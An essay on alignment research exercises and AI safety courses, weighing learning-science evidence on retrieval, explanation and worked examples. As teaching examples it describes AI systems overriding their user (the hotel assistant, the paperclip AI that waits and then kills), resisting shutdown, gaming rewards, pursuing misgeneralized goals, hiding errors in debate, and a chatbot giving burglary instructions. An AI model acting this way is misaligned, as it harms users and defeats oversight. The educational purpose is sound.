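Alignment researchers have written exercises in which readers apply the ideas they have read about. Some have answers readers can check, such as a calculation or the result of an old experiment. Others are questions that researchers haven't settled, so a reader may not find out whether she was right. She can still correct part of her answer by using a toy model or asking what a claim assumes. No published study seems to have measured whether any of these exercises improves understanding.

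### Richard Ngo's list

Richard Ngo published *Alignment research exercises* in 2022 because people who wanted to get better at thinking about alignment had trouble knowing where to start. He rated most of the few dozen exercises from one to three stars for difficulty. He assumed readers had roughly the background taught in his *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a course that required some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation but no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who has only watched a few videos would struggle with most of the exercises.

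Some exercises have a definite answer, so readers can find out that they guessed wrong. In one, 1,000 people each own a left shoe, 1,001 people each own a right shoe, and a pair sells for $10. Ngo asks how they can split the money so that no group would do better by trading on its own. The only such split gives every left-shoe owner $10 and every right-shoe owner nothing. Under any other split, including $5 each, somebody with a right shoe would offer to take less.

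In another exercise, readers predict the outcome of an experiment. Researchers kept flour beetles in groups and repeatedly bred from the smallest groups, to see whether the beetles would evolve to restrain their breeding. Instead, they evolved to eat more eggs and larvae. This is a good exercise for newcomers to alignment because it shows that selecting for a score can produce an unexpected way of achieving it, and nobody has to argue about the answer.

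One of Ngo's hardest exercises is to propose a way to get an AI to report what it knows, which was an open research problem with a prize. He hadn't tried to solve all the exercises himself and warned that his star ratings might be far off. He also asked readers to keep questioning whether each exercise was useful.

### An imitator that drifts off course

One of the one-star exercises is to explain why a program that imitates a person can do well over a few steps but badly over many, and how to fix this.

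Take a program that learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver. At each step, it has a small probability $\varepsilon$ of steering wrongly. The careful driver never ended up on the verge, so the recordings don't show how to get back from there. In the worst case, the program gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The probability that it has gone off course by step $t$ is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so the expected number of bad steps in a drive of $T$ steps is

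$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\approx\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

as long as $\varepsilon T$ is small. Doubling the length of a short drive therefore produces about four times as many bad steps.

The fix is to let the program drive, record the situations it gets into, ask the careful driver what she would do in them, and add her answers to the training data. Robotics researchers published this method in 2011 under the name DAgger. Suppose the program then has a one in five chance of getting back on course at each step. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the expected numbers of bad steps are:

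| Length of drive | Never recovers | Learns to recover |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 steps | 368 | 5 |

Someone who has read that "errors compound" can restate the idea, but she needs something like this calculation to predict that a ten-step test would hardly reveal the problem. She should also be able to explain that this isn't goal misgeneralization, because the program, unlike the CoinRun agent, is incompetent once it has left the road.

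### A proof about perfect debaters

In a three-star exercise, readers rederive proofs from several papers. For two of the papers, they must also explain what the authors assume about how well the agents perform, and how that assumption might fail in practice. One of the two is about debate, a proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. Their proof uses computational complexity theory, but a small example shows how such a proof can work.

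A judge wants to know the sum of 1,024 numbers but has time to look up only one of them. One AI system states a total, then a subtotal for each half of the list. A second system picks a half to dispute. They repeat this process on the disputed half, and after ten rounds only one number is left, which the judge looks up.

If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false, because two true subtotals would add up to the true total. A perfect challenger always picks a false subtotal, so the number the judge finally checks is wrong. If the total is true, the claimant can give true subtotals throughout and win. With perfect play, the claimant can therefore win only with the true total, and the judge checks just ten additions and one number.

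The proof assumes that the challenger can always tell which half is false. Suppose instead that it picks the false half with probability $p$ in each round, and that the claimant always hides the error in one half. The challenger then exposes the error with probability $p^{10}$, which is about 60% if $p$ is 0.95. If the challenger has to guess, the probability is 1 in 1,024, no better than if the judge looked up a number at random.

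Something similar can happen in ordinary arguments. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and neither side knows where. So the result about debate is a theorem about perfect players, and we can learn only from experiments how close trained systems come to perfect play. A reader who can explain this has passed the fourth test, on how well supported a claim is.

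### An answer that didn't help

Ngo linked to answers for some exercises, but an answer can be as hard to follow as the question. In one exercise, he asks readers to explain why cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't solve the alignment problem. In this approach, the AI starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. A commenter who followed the link to the answer had "a great deal of difficulty" seeing how it was relevant. The commenter couldn't see how the answer's assumptions about agents and utility functions gave any reason to expect such an AI to kill people.

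Scott Alexander also took a long time to understand fully updated deference, the argument behind that answer. When he explained it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), he felt silly for having taken so long. His example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It has a reason to leave people alone until it knows the colour. Once it asks and learns that the colour is red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

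The argument is easier to check in a toy model from Stuart Russell, in which an AI assistant has to decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average, but asking first is worth 18, because Alice refuses whenever the value is negative and the remaining 60% of cases are worth 30 on average.

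Now suppose the programmers made a mistake, and the assistant's score for the hotel is always 30 points higher than its real value to Alice. The score runs from −40 to 60, and she agrees only when it is above 30.

| What the assistant does | Average result by its own score | Chance of a booking Alice doesn't want |
|---|---|---|
| Books at once | 10 | 70% |
| Asks Alice and obeys | 13.5 | 0% |
| Works out its score, then decides alone | 18 | 30% |

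If the assistant can't learn anything more, it asks Alice. Once it can work out its own score, it gets a better result by ignoring her, and she would have refused half of its bookings.

Experts disagree about how much this matters. If the programmers make no mistake, an assistant that decides alone will book exactly when Alice would have agreed. A defender of the approach can therefore blame the mistake rather than the way the assistant handles uncertainty. Russell told Alexander that such an AI really would let itself be shut off. In *Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a commenter who rejects the approach for other reasons doesn't find this argument against it very compelling. Alexander thinks the argument applies even if the AI's goal is only 0.1% wrong. With a mistake of one point, the hotel assistant would make an unwanted booking only 1% of the time, and Alice would lose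 at most a point. The disagreement is partly about whether small mistakes still do little harm when a far more capable system acts on them, which the hotel example can't settle.

Ngo's wording also gives away part of the answer. A reader asked to explain why an approach fails may write a confident paragraph without considering whether it does. Ngo could instead have asked what has to be true for the assistant to keep asking Alice, a question with an answer that supporters and critics could both accept.

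### Vivek Hebbar's problems

Vivek Hebbar wrote his alignment problems in 2022, partly to select people who wanted to work with him and Nate Soares. He described them as basically research questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute offered prizes for excellent answers, probably around $5,000.

In one problem, the reader has an infinitely fast computer and must design an AI that fills the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond replaces human values because it is much easier to define. Hebbar wants detailed pseudocode, since a description in words can hide the hard part. "Search every plan and pick the one that produces the most diamond" sounds complete until the reader has to write the function that counts diamond. If that function counts diamonds in a camera image, the best plan may be to hold a photograph in front of the camera. Rozenblit and Keil similarly asked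 people to connect every step in how a zipper works. The diamond problem mainly tests whether readers can derive predictions.

Another exercise separately tests whether readers can restate an idea and whether they can judge the support for it. The reader summarises an alignment idea in at most 100 words, then uses up to 100 more to say what would have to be true of the world for it to work. For debate, the second summary would have to say that challengers must be able to find the mistakes. Presumably, many people could write the first summary but would struggle with the second.

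Hebbar also asks readers to choose an alignment proposal and a specific task for the AI, then apply two or three of Yudkowsky's arguments for doom to that combination. For each argument, readers must say what it means in that case, whether it holds, and which loopholes might avoid it. The exercise tests transfer as well as prediction, because someone who has only memorised the arguments won't know what they imply for, say, a robot guarding a diamond in a vault.

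### Proposing and breaking solutions

In the alignment game tree, players list strategies for making AI safe, ways each strategy could fail, ways to repair the strategy, and ways the repairs could fail. John Wentworth tried this with about 15 people in 2022 and describes it in *MATS Models*. They wrote the tree as a huge nested list in a shared document. He found the result delightfully chaotic, but many participants complained that it was unmanageable.

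One such document, *Alignment Game Tree*, starts with a proposal to have one model learn human values from the world and then to train another model on those values. An objection listed under the proposal is that it does not solve inner alignment by itself. That may be true, but a player could write the same objection under almost any proposal without knowing what inner alignment is, and it would then be a password in Yudkowsky's sense. A better objection would describe a situation in which the second model behaves well during training and badly afterwards.

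Soares suggested a version of the game that forces players to be specific. One player describes how an AI would go wrong after training, and the other names a training situation that would have exposed the problem. The first player then has to find a subtler failure. Players have to make a prediction on every turn, whereas the plain game tree can reward restating.

*An exercise to build intuitions on AI risk* explains why people use such games. Scientists usually develop good judgment by finding out from experiments that they were wrong, but nobody can run experiments on AI systems that don't exist yet, so another player's objections have to take their place. In the essay's example, a player proposes an AI that only answers questions, so that it has no reason to act against people. The other player objects that six months later a rival laboratory might build a system that does act. The first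 player then suggests asking the safe AI how to persuade the rival to stop.

The exercise's weakness is that two players who share a mistake won't correct each other. The essay recommends setting experts' opinions aside during the exercise, which makes sense as practice in thinking but increases this risk. It also recommends showing the proposal to someone who is optimistic about similar ideas, which should help.

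Wentworth hopes players will discover the important problems sooner. He says that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant reached essentially the same problem by very different paths, which is how to match an AI's concepts with people's. But they all work in one small field, so their agreement is weak evidence that the game leads players to the important problems.

### Inventing new examples

Wentworth's series *Framing Practicum* covers mathematical ideas that are useful well beyond mathematics. He thinks the hard part of using such an idea is noticing where it applies, so each post explains a concept and asks readers for three examples they haven't seen before. For stable equilibrium, a state that a system returns to after a small push, readers suggested the number of houses on fire in a city and the number of tabs open in a browser. This is a demanding form of the sorting test because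 readers have to find the cases as well as sort them.

However, the rules don't require answers to be correct, and they allow the person running the challenge to delete an unkind comment even if it is valuable. That probably encourages people to take part, but it also makes wrong examples more likely to go uncorrected.

A guest post, *Framing Practicum: Semistable Equilibrium*, shows how an exact definition can help. A semistable equilibrium attracts a system from one side and repels it on the other. For example, if a quantity $x$ changes at the rate $x^2$, it rises towards zero when it starts just below zero and moves away when it starts just above. One reader suggested a meteor burning up in the atmosphere but admitted that it didn't quite fit. Others suggested examples such as a business that needs investment until it becomes profitable. That is more like pushing a ball over a hill, where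 a ball resting exactly on top would roll away after a push in either direction.

Wentworth questioned the concept itself, arguing that semistable equilibria in the strict mathematical sense should almost never occur because the slightest change destroys them. A rate of $x^2-0.01$ gives a stable resting point at −0.1 and an unstable one at 0.1, while $x^2+0.01$ gives none. He still found the idea valuable and paid the post's author $40 for it, and said he would have added $10 for a better name and a definition that fitted the examples more cleanly. He could make this criticism because the concept had an equation, whereas inner misalignment has no agreed definition to check an example against.

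Google DeepMind used the same kind of exercise for an alignment idea in 2025, in *A short course on AGI safety from the GDM Alignment team*. In the *AGI safety course workbook*, Rohin Shah asks readers to invent a task, a misaligned goal, and an instrumental subgoal that would help the AI achieve that goal. A reader of the announcement suggested an AI chess teacher whose misaligned goal is to play as many moves as possible and whose subgoal is to keep operating.

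The answer is partly right. Making sure the student doesn't quit is instrumental because it leads to more moves. Dragging out each game, which the reader also listed, produces more moves directly, so it is closer to the goal. One example can only show that a subgoal helps with one goal. To show convergence, the reader would have to change the goal and check that the subgoal still helps. For example, a chess teacher that wanted to win as many games as possible would also need a student who doesn't quit.

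### Correcting a reader when experts disagree

Victoria Krakovna's part of the workbook is a sorting quiz in which one possible answer is "it depends". In one question, OpenAI's model InstructGPT gives detailed instructions for breaking into a neighbour's house, although OpenAI trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* explains why such cases are hard to sort. OpenAI had told the raters who scored answers during training to put helpfulness first, and the model's developers guessed that some raters would have scored a harmful answer highly and others would not. The example is goal misgeneralization if the raters would have preferred a polite refusal, and otherwise it is specification gaming, because the model did what the training rewarded.

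A reader who only answers "it depends" might be guessing or avoiding the question. A teacher should give full marks to a reader who says that the missing fact is how the raters would have reacted to a refusal. The method also works for larger disputes, such as whether superhuman AI will resist being switched off. Although nobody can mark the prediction itself, a teacher can mark whether the reader knows what the argument assumes and what would follow if an assumption were false.

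Toy models help in the same way. A commenter on Ngo's list wanted more examples like a small grid in which two descriptions of a program's goal mostly agree but predict different behaviour in new situations. The DeepMind workbook gives extra credit for an example that the reader can implement and run. When she runs it, she may find that her program doesn't behave as she expected, and she can see this without relying on expert opinion about future AI. She still won't know whether a real system would resemble her program.

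For other questions, a teacher could supply several model answers. Ngo's question about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning has at least three. One is the argument about the hotel. The commenter who found that kind of answer unhelpful argued instead that such an AI can learn only as much as its human teacher can demonstrate or communicate, so people won't use the method to train superhuman systems. Alexander's answer is that nobody knows how to build this kind of uncertainty into modern AI systems, though Russell replies that this is true only of systems based on deep learning. A reader who saw only one of these answers might wrongly mark her own as a mistake.

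If she sees all three, she runs the opposite risk of picking the one most like her own and feeling confirmed. A sensible precaution might be to write down, before she looks, what would make her answer wrong.

### Categories that are hard to think around

Exercises can also make a set of categories so familiar that readers stop noticing them. In the discussion of Ngo's list, one commenter recalled thinking that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) might have done more harm than good, because it introduced many distinctions that were then hard to think outside of. The commenter's first example was Bostrom's division of superintelligence into speed, collective and quality types. Another commenter worried about absorbing terms such as "objective" and "reward" without noticing, but found that developing new concepts alone was slow and brought little feedback.

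The first commenter particularly liked the exercises in which Ngo asks for an alternative formulation. For example, he asks for other ways to measure how far a neural network divides into separate parts, or another test of whether a network is planning. He also asks what we would see if a popular hypothesis about the structure of networks were false.

Some of these exercises don't require readers to question the larger framework. In one, Ngo asks for a new type of human feedback, based on a paper that treats all such feedback as a choice from a set of options, each of which gives a robot information about the behaviour the person wants. A reader might suggest locking the study before the robot vacuum starts. The options are the doors the person could lock, and each choice corresponds to cleaning the rooms that remain open. This is good practice in applying the framework to a new case, but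 it won't lead the reader to doubt that feedback is a choice. For that, the reader would need a case that doesn't fit, such as someone who locks the study every evening out of habit.

In a course exercise from the Cooperative AI Foundation, learners list four real situations in which everyone's interests coincide, four in which they conflict, and four that are mixed. Then they look for one they can't place in any category.

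A reader of alignment explainers could try something similar with CoinRun by describing what went wrong without the word "goal", perhaps as a habit of pressing "right". If she can't, she may have been relying on the word instead of understanding the behaviour.

### Evidence that the exercises work

Some evidence suggests that people value these exercises. The moderators of the forum where Ngo published his list featured it, commenting that exercises are crucial for mastering a topic and transferring knowledge. *List of technical AI safety exercises and projects* (2023) also includes his list. But neither shows how many people completed an exercise, or what they could do afterwards that they couldn't before.

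People told Wentworth that doing each of his workshops once was very valuable, but he said he had no idea how often they would need to repeat them or whether the skills would last. The participants' judgments may be unreliable, since the Harvard physics students felt they had learned more from the lectures that taught them less.

The mathematician Evan Chen, who blogs as vEnhance, had read a great deal about a topic in algebraic geometry and proved one of its general results on paper, but he only felt that he understood it after working through one concrete example. His experience suggests that exercises can add something to reading, but someone would have had to test him on another example to find out whether the first had helped.

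## Courses that ask participants to recall and apply

BlueDot Impact and Lens Academy run AI safety courses in which participants have to explain and use what they read. BlueDot has reported rising numbers of completed projects, but neither organisation has published test results showing what its participants understand. Experiments in other subjects support most of the methods these courses use or could add, with average gains of around half a standard deviation. However, each method can fail, and a course that uses them takes longer and some participants may drop out.

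### How BlueDot's course changed

In 2022, the alignment course that later became BlueDot Impact's was a fixed list of readings, with a few open-ended questions for each weekly discussion. At the start of 2023, BlueDot still did not know whether participants did the readings, and it did not track attendance. It redesigned the course that year using research on learning.

By 2024, participants did the reading and wrote answers to exercises before meeting in small groups with a facilitator. In one popular activity, two partners research different topics, explain them to each other, and then discuss both with the group. Jones (2024), in *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that participants felt obliged to prepare because someone was relying on them, but that the activity went badly when one partner hadn't prepared. In another session, participants tried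 to break real AI models. The June 2024 course added comprehension questions that participants marked themselves.

BlueDot Impact also changed the projects at the end of its course. In early 2023, they were more about topics such as career planning. It later asked participants to do actual research because "skill transfer is hard" and planning research is poor practice for doing it. From June 2024, it also kept each group together for the project weeks and provided templates and examples of good projects.

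| Course | Attended the last learning session | Submitted a project | Submitted a project rated high-quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 44% (estimate) | 17% | not reported |
| March 2024 | 74% | 36% | 15% |
| June 2024 | 67% | 50% | 28% |

(A later BlueDot review gives the March 2024 attendance as 71%.) These figures are high for free online courses. Jones cites completion rates of 2–15% for eight-week online courses in general, although many of those admit anyone who signs up, while BlueDot selects its participants.

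Attendance mostly measures commitment. Projects are better evidence of understanding, since judges scored them for communication, relevance and research quality, giving research quality double weight. But someone could do a good project on how to make chatbots refuse dangerous requests and still think the boat racer was a case of inner misalignment. The templates may also explain much of the improvement in June. BlueDot Impact compared projects whose proposals had received staff comments with projects whose proposals hadn't, and found no statistically significant difference in how many people submitted, how many projects were high-quality, or any of the scores.

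### What participants could explain eight weeks later

In September 2024, BlueDot Impact asked participants in interviews to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had studied about eight weeks earlier. This is the closest either organisation has come to publishing a delayed test. A full answer would have been roughly that people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, the comparisons give each response a score, a second model learns to predict the scores, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for changing too much.

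Most participants gave an accurate but vague account, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce more of what they like. Few could explain the steps in between. Participants tended to know that the method can produce flattery or convincing errors, because people often pick answers that please them or look right. So most could restate the idea and give at least one consequence, though they may have remembered the consequence from the readings rather than worked it out. BlueDot didn't ask them to sort new cases. It reported no numbers, and the people who had dropped out didn't reply to its invitations.

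Participants in the same interviews described the illusion of understanding fairly directly. They said having to discuss the material made them realise they didn't understand it as well as they had thought, and they found this motivating. They also said people got confused about inner and outer alignment. Most had asked chatbots to explain difficult papers in simpler language, and some discovered only in the session that the chatbot had made something up. But the course included research papers as well as plain-language material, so we can't tell how much of the misplaced confidence came from accessible explainers.

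BlueDot Impact hasn't published participants' ratings of their own understanding. The "Subjective participant understanding" section of its review of the June course gives the staff's impressions, based on interviews, exercises and projects. Staff thought participants picked up knowledge very well but did less well on skills such as critical thinking. Participants did rate the core readings and videos, giving them an average of 4.35 out of 5 in March 2024, but those ratings measure how much participants liked the material, which is a poor guide to how much they learned.

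Career figures measure understanding even less directly. Of the 342 people accepted in 2022, 18 were already working on AI safety, and BlueDot Impact counted 123 doing so roughly full-time two years later. Twenty of those 123 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be doing this work without the course. It now advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. But BlueDot rejects more than half of the applicants to its introductory strategy course and looks for people who are already taking action, many of whom would presumably have found such roles anyway.

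BlueDot Impact's current technical course takes 30 hours. It asks participants to spend two to three hours reading and writing for each unit, followed by a two-hour discussion. BlueDot now runs projects as a separate programme. Its advice to facilitators has also become stricter. Its August 2026 guide recommends asking unprepared participants to attend another session. The facilitator who wrote the guide used to let them listen in silence, but found that they often turned up unprepared again.

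### Lens Academy's recall exercises

Lens Academy offers free courses focused on the risk that a superintelligent AI will have the wrong goals. It complains that most AI safety courses measure exposure, such as whether somebody has read an article, and tries instead to measure whether students can explain a concept and apply it in a new context. An AI tutor interrupts the reading to ask students to explain a concept in their own words, then helps them improve the explanation. AI also marks written tests and role-play conversations, and students meet weekly in volunteer-led groups. Because so much of this is automated, Lens Academy hopes to spend less than $10 per student.

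Lens Academy's six-week introduction uses *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as its main text. A participant describes the weekly routine in *Reflections on Lens Academy*. After each chapter, students spend a few minutes writing down everything they can remember without looking back. They then say what confused them, which claims they doubted and which assumptions they noticed. Next, they answer questions, many of which ask them to analyse an argument or explain their reasoning, and get feedback on their answers. A partner also checks that each student has done the reading.

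The participant began to read differently, expecting to have to reconstruct the argument afterwards. The method should produce this change, but the account gives no example of an idea that its writer had previously misunderstood and could now apply. Lens had taught only 20 students when it described its method, and it has published no test scores. It planned to add spaced repetition, which brings material back at intervals, but had not yet done so.

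The AI tutor could help or hinder learning, depending on how students use it. In a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students practised maths. Compared with students who practised alone, those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did much better during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided most of the harm but didn't improve exam results. Lens's tutor is more like the second version because it questions students, but the participant also asked it to explain passages in simpler language.

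### What experiments say about the methods

Writing down a chapter from memory is a form of retrieval practice. Trying to recall an idea makes it easier to recall later and shows learners what they have forgotten. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had some students read a short passage four times and others read it once and then try three times to write it down from memory. Five minutes later, the rereaders remembered more, 83% against 71%. After a week, the rereaders remembered 40%, while the students who had practiced recall remembered 61%. The rereaders had also been more confident that they would remember the passage.

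Yang and colleagues (2021) pooled 222 studies of quizzes in real classrooms and found an average gain of 0.50 standard deviations. Applying an idea is harder than recalling it. Steven Pan and Timothy Rickard (2018) found that retrieval practice helps people with new kinds of question, by 0.40 standard deviations on average, but that there may be little or no benefit if they recalled badly during practice or the practice involved no elaboration. A student who has practised the sentence "most goals favour survival" and can still produce it a month later may be no better at spotting a goal that doesn't favour survival.

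BlueDot's paired explanations and the Lens tutor's questions both rely on people learning by explaining. To explain why one sentence follows from another, a reader has to supply the steps the author left out. In 1994, Michelene Chi and colleagues asked 14 schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a text about the circulation of blood, while 10 others read the text twice. The first group's scores rose by 32% and the second group's by 22%, though the first group spent longer on the text. A 2018 review by Bisra and colleagues found that explaining improved learning by an average of 0.55 standard deviations.

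Explaining can hinder learning when the material has exceptions. Joseph Williams and colleagues showed in 2013 that people who explained to themselves why items belonged in a category looked for one broad pattern and were slower to learn the items that did not fit it. Alignment has many such exceptions. For example, a student with a satisfying explanation of why machines would resist shutdown may overlook a machine whose goal is to be switched off.

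Neither organisation describes much use of worked examples, in which a teacher shows every step of a solution before students try a similar problem. Beginners who go straight to problems use most of their attention looking for the next step and have little left for noticing why it works. John Sweller and Graham Cooper tested this with algebra in 1985. Students who studied examples finished the material in 32 seconds, while those who solved the same material as problems took 186. The first group then solved similar test problems in 44 seconds, compared with 78 for the second, but had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

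Barbieri and colleagues (2023) found that worked examples in mathematics had an average effect size of 0.48. The benefit was smaller when researchers added prompts to self-explain, so a course designer can't assume that combining two good methods will work better than using one. Worked examples also stop helping people who already know the material, because they have to read through steps they could have done in their heads. In a 2025 review by Tetzlaff and colleagues, extra guidance helped beginners learn more, with an effect size of about 0.5, but people with more knowledge learned less, by about 0.4. This is awkward for courses that put engineers and policy analysts in the same group. Almost all of the very low ratings in BlueDot's March 2024 course came from people who found something too hard or too easy. The two complaints were about equally common, and sometimes concerned the same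 reading.

A teacher can also present two cases together and ask how they are alike or different. Jeffrey Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) gave management students two stories about negotiation that used the same strategy. Students who compared the stories were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in their own negotiation as students who studied each story separately. Contrasting cases look alike but differ in the feature that matters, as CoinRun and the boat race do. Across 57 experiments on comparing cases, Alfieri and colleagues (2013) found an average effect size of 0.50. Learners still need an explanation, though. Daniel Schwartz and John Bransford (1998) found that analysing contrasting data prepared students to learn from a lecture, but students who did more analysis instead of hearing the lecture did poorly.

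Refutation texts state a common mistake, say that it is wrong, and explain why. Readers who see only the correct idea may fit it around the mistake without noticing the conflict. Derek Muller and colleagues tested refutation in 2008 with online videos about Newton's laws, so their experiment is the closest of these to a popular explainer. They randomly assigned 364 physics students to one of four videos. Students who watched a version that raised and refuted common misconceptions learned 0.79 standard deviations more than those who watched a concise lecture, and students with the least prior knowledge gained the most. Schroeder and Kucera (2022) found a smaller average effect of 0.41 across studies.

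Writing such a text requires knowing what readers get wrong and being sure of the right answer, both of which are difficult in alignment. An explainer written before the o3 experiment might have flatly called it a mistake to think that trained systems seek reward, and its readers would have replaced one overconfident belief with another.

These averages come from subjects such as algebra and biology, where the teacher can mark the answer. Researchers also often compared the methods with something undemanding, such as rereading. I would be surprised if the methods did nothing for alignment ideas, but a gain of half a standard deviation is probably optimistic.

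### One claim in six steps

A course unit that combined these methods could teach the single claim that a system can do well in training and still skilfully pursue the wrong goal in a new setting. The worked example comes from another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, and the numbers of keys and chests are only for illustration.

1. Prediction (5 minutes). An agent moves around a maze and earns a point for each chest it opens. Every chest uses up one key. In training there are always more chests than keys. Now someone builds a maze with ten keys and three chests. What will the agent do? Write down an answer and how sure you are.

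2. Short reading (5 minutes). "Training rewards what a system does, so it can't separate two goals that always lead to the same score. People often assume that a system which fails in a new place must have become clumsy. Sometimes it has. But it may also keep all its skills and use them for a goal that only happened to earn points before."

3. Worked case (5 minutes). While keys were scarce, an agent that wanted keys and an agent that wanted chests would both have picked up every key they could. With three chests, a fourth key is useless. An agent that wants chests should stop at three keys, and one that wants keys should carry on. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, their agent went on collecting keys it didn't need. It still found its way around the maze, so clumsiness doesn't explain the result.

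4. New cases to sort (10 minutes). A cleaning robot earns points for the dirt it picks up, and in training the dirt is always under the table. In a new room, the dirt is by the door. Robot A steers neatly round the cat and cleans the spotless floor under the table. Robot B gets tangled in a rug. Robot C empties its own bag and picks up the same dirt again. Which of them fits the claim? Only A does. B has lost its skill, and C is scoring very well on the reward its designers chose. Then a harder question: A might be heading for tables or for dark places, so how could you find out? Put a lamp under the table.

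5. Standing (5 minutes). Label three statements. "Researchers have trained game-playing agents that did this" is an experimental finding. "A very capable future system would probably do this, with disastrous results" is an informal argument. "Evolution did this to us, which is why we like sugar" is an analogy. Nothing on the list is a theorem.

6. Delayed recall (10 minutes, a week later and again after a month). On a blank page, write down the claim, one example, and one thing the example doesn't prove. Then try a new case. A farm robot learned to water dry plants in a field where dry plants were always yellow, and it is now drowning a bed of healthy daffodils. What would you have changed in its training?

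The learner makes a prediction before reading, so the reading can refute a mistake she may just have made. The three robots are contrasting cases. A learner who answers the first question correctly and for the right reason could skip to the fourth step, since the worked case would only slow her down. A provider could check whether the unit works by using it as the exercise version in the proposed test of 300 readers.

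### What it costs

The unit covers one claim and takes about 50 minutes, including both recall sessions. BlueDot's technical course has 12 to 18 hours for reading and writing, enough for 14 to 21 such units if participants did nothing else. To adopt this format, the course would have to drop a lot of material, and participants who came for an overview of the field might reasonably object.

More work may also drive people away. BlueDot thinks attendance fell in June 2024 because it had added a week to the course. Losses like this can make a demanding course look better than it is. Suppose 100 people start a short course, 80 finish, and 40 of those can sort new cases. If 100 people start a longer course, 50 finish, and 35 of those can sort new cases, the success rate among finishers rises from 50% to 70%, but fewer finishers have the skill. The people who left may have learned something too,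 so a fair comparison would test everyone who started.

Exercises can also teach participants to produce the expected answer. BlueDot's guide advises facilitators to write down a "correct" answer before each session. This helps them challenge weak answers but could tempt them to steer everybody towards their own. In BlueDot's voting activities, participants "agreed probably too much", and Jones looked for more controversial statements. If an AI marks answers against a fixed list of criteria, students may learn which phrases earn points. They could even choose the right labels in the fifth step without understanding them, if they notice that "informal argument" is usually right for anything about the future.

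The risk is greater when the teacher also wants to persuade. Lens wants more people to understand why superintelligence "might end everything", and BlueDot Impact's staff count it as a failure when participants don't grasp the impact of catastrophic risks. A participant who understands every step of the argument but thinks, like Thorstad, that one of them fails should get full marks. One safeguard is to have people argue for a position they didn't choose. BlueDot's *Context Week*, a four-day experiment with 24 participants in 2026, included such debates, but its page gives no results.

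### When a short explainer is enough

Most people who watch a video about AI will never take a 30-hour course, and they don't need to. A short explainer meant to interest them succeeds if they come away knowing that the problem exists, roughly how sure researchers are about it, and where to learn more. Six steps and a reminder a month later would put off nearly all of them, including some who would have gone on to study the subject properly. BlueDot itself sends people who haven't thought seriously about AI risk to a two-hour course they can take alone.

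A short explainer causes trouble mainly when it is presented as more than an introduction. An honest caveat, such as "this is an argument, and researchers disagree about it", takes a few seconds to read.

A writer can also borrow the unit's first step, which is to ask for a prediction. Catherine Crouch and colleagues (2004) studied demonstrations in physics lectures at Harvard. Among students who only watched a demonstration, 24% could later explain the result correctly, hardly more than the 22% of students who had never seen it. Among students who first predicted what would happen, 30% could. The gain was small, but the predictions added only about two minutes. The writer of a video about CoinRun could pause it just after the researchers move the coin and ask viewers where the agent will go.
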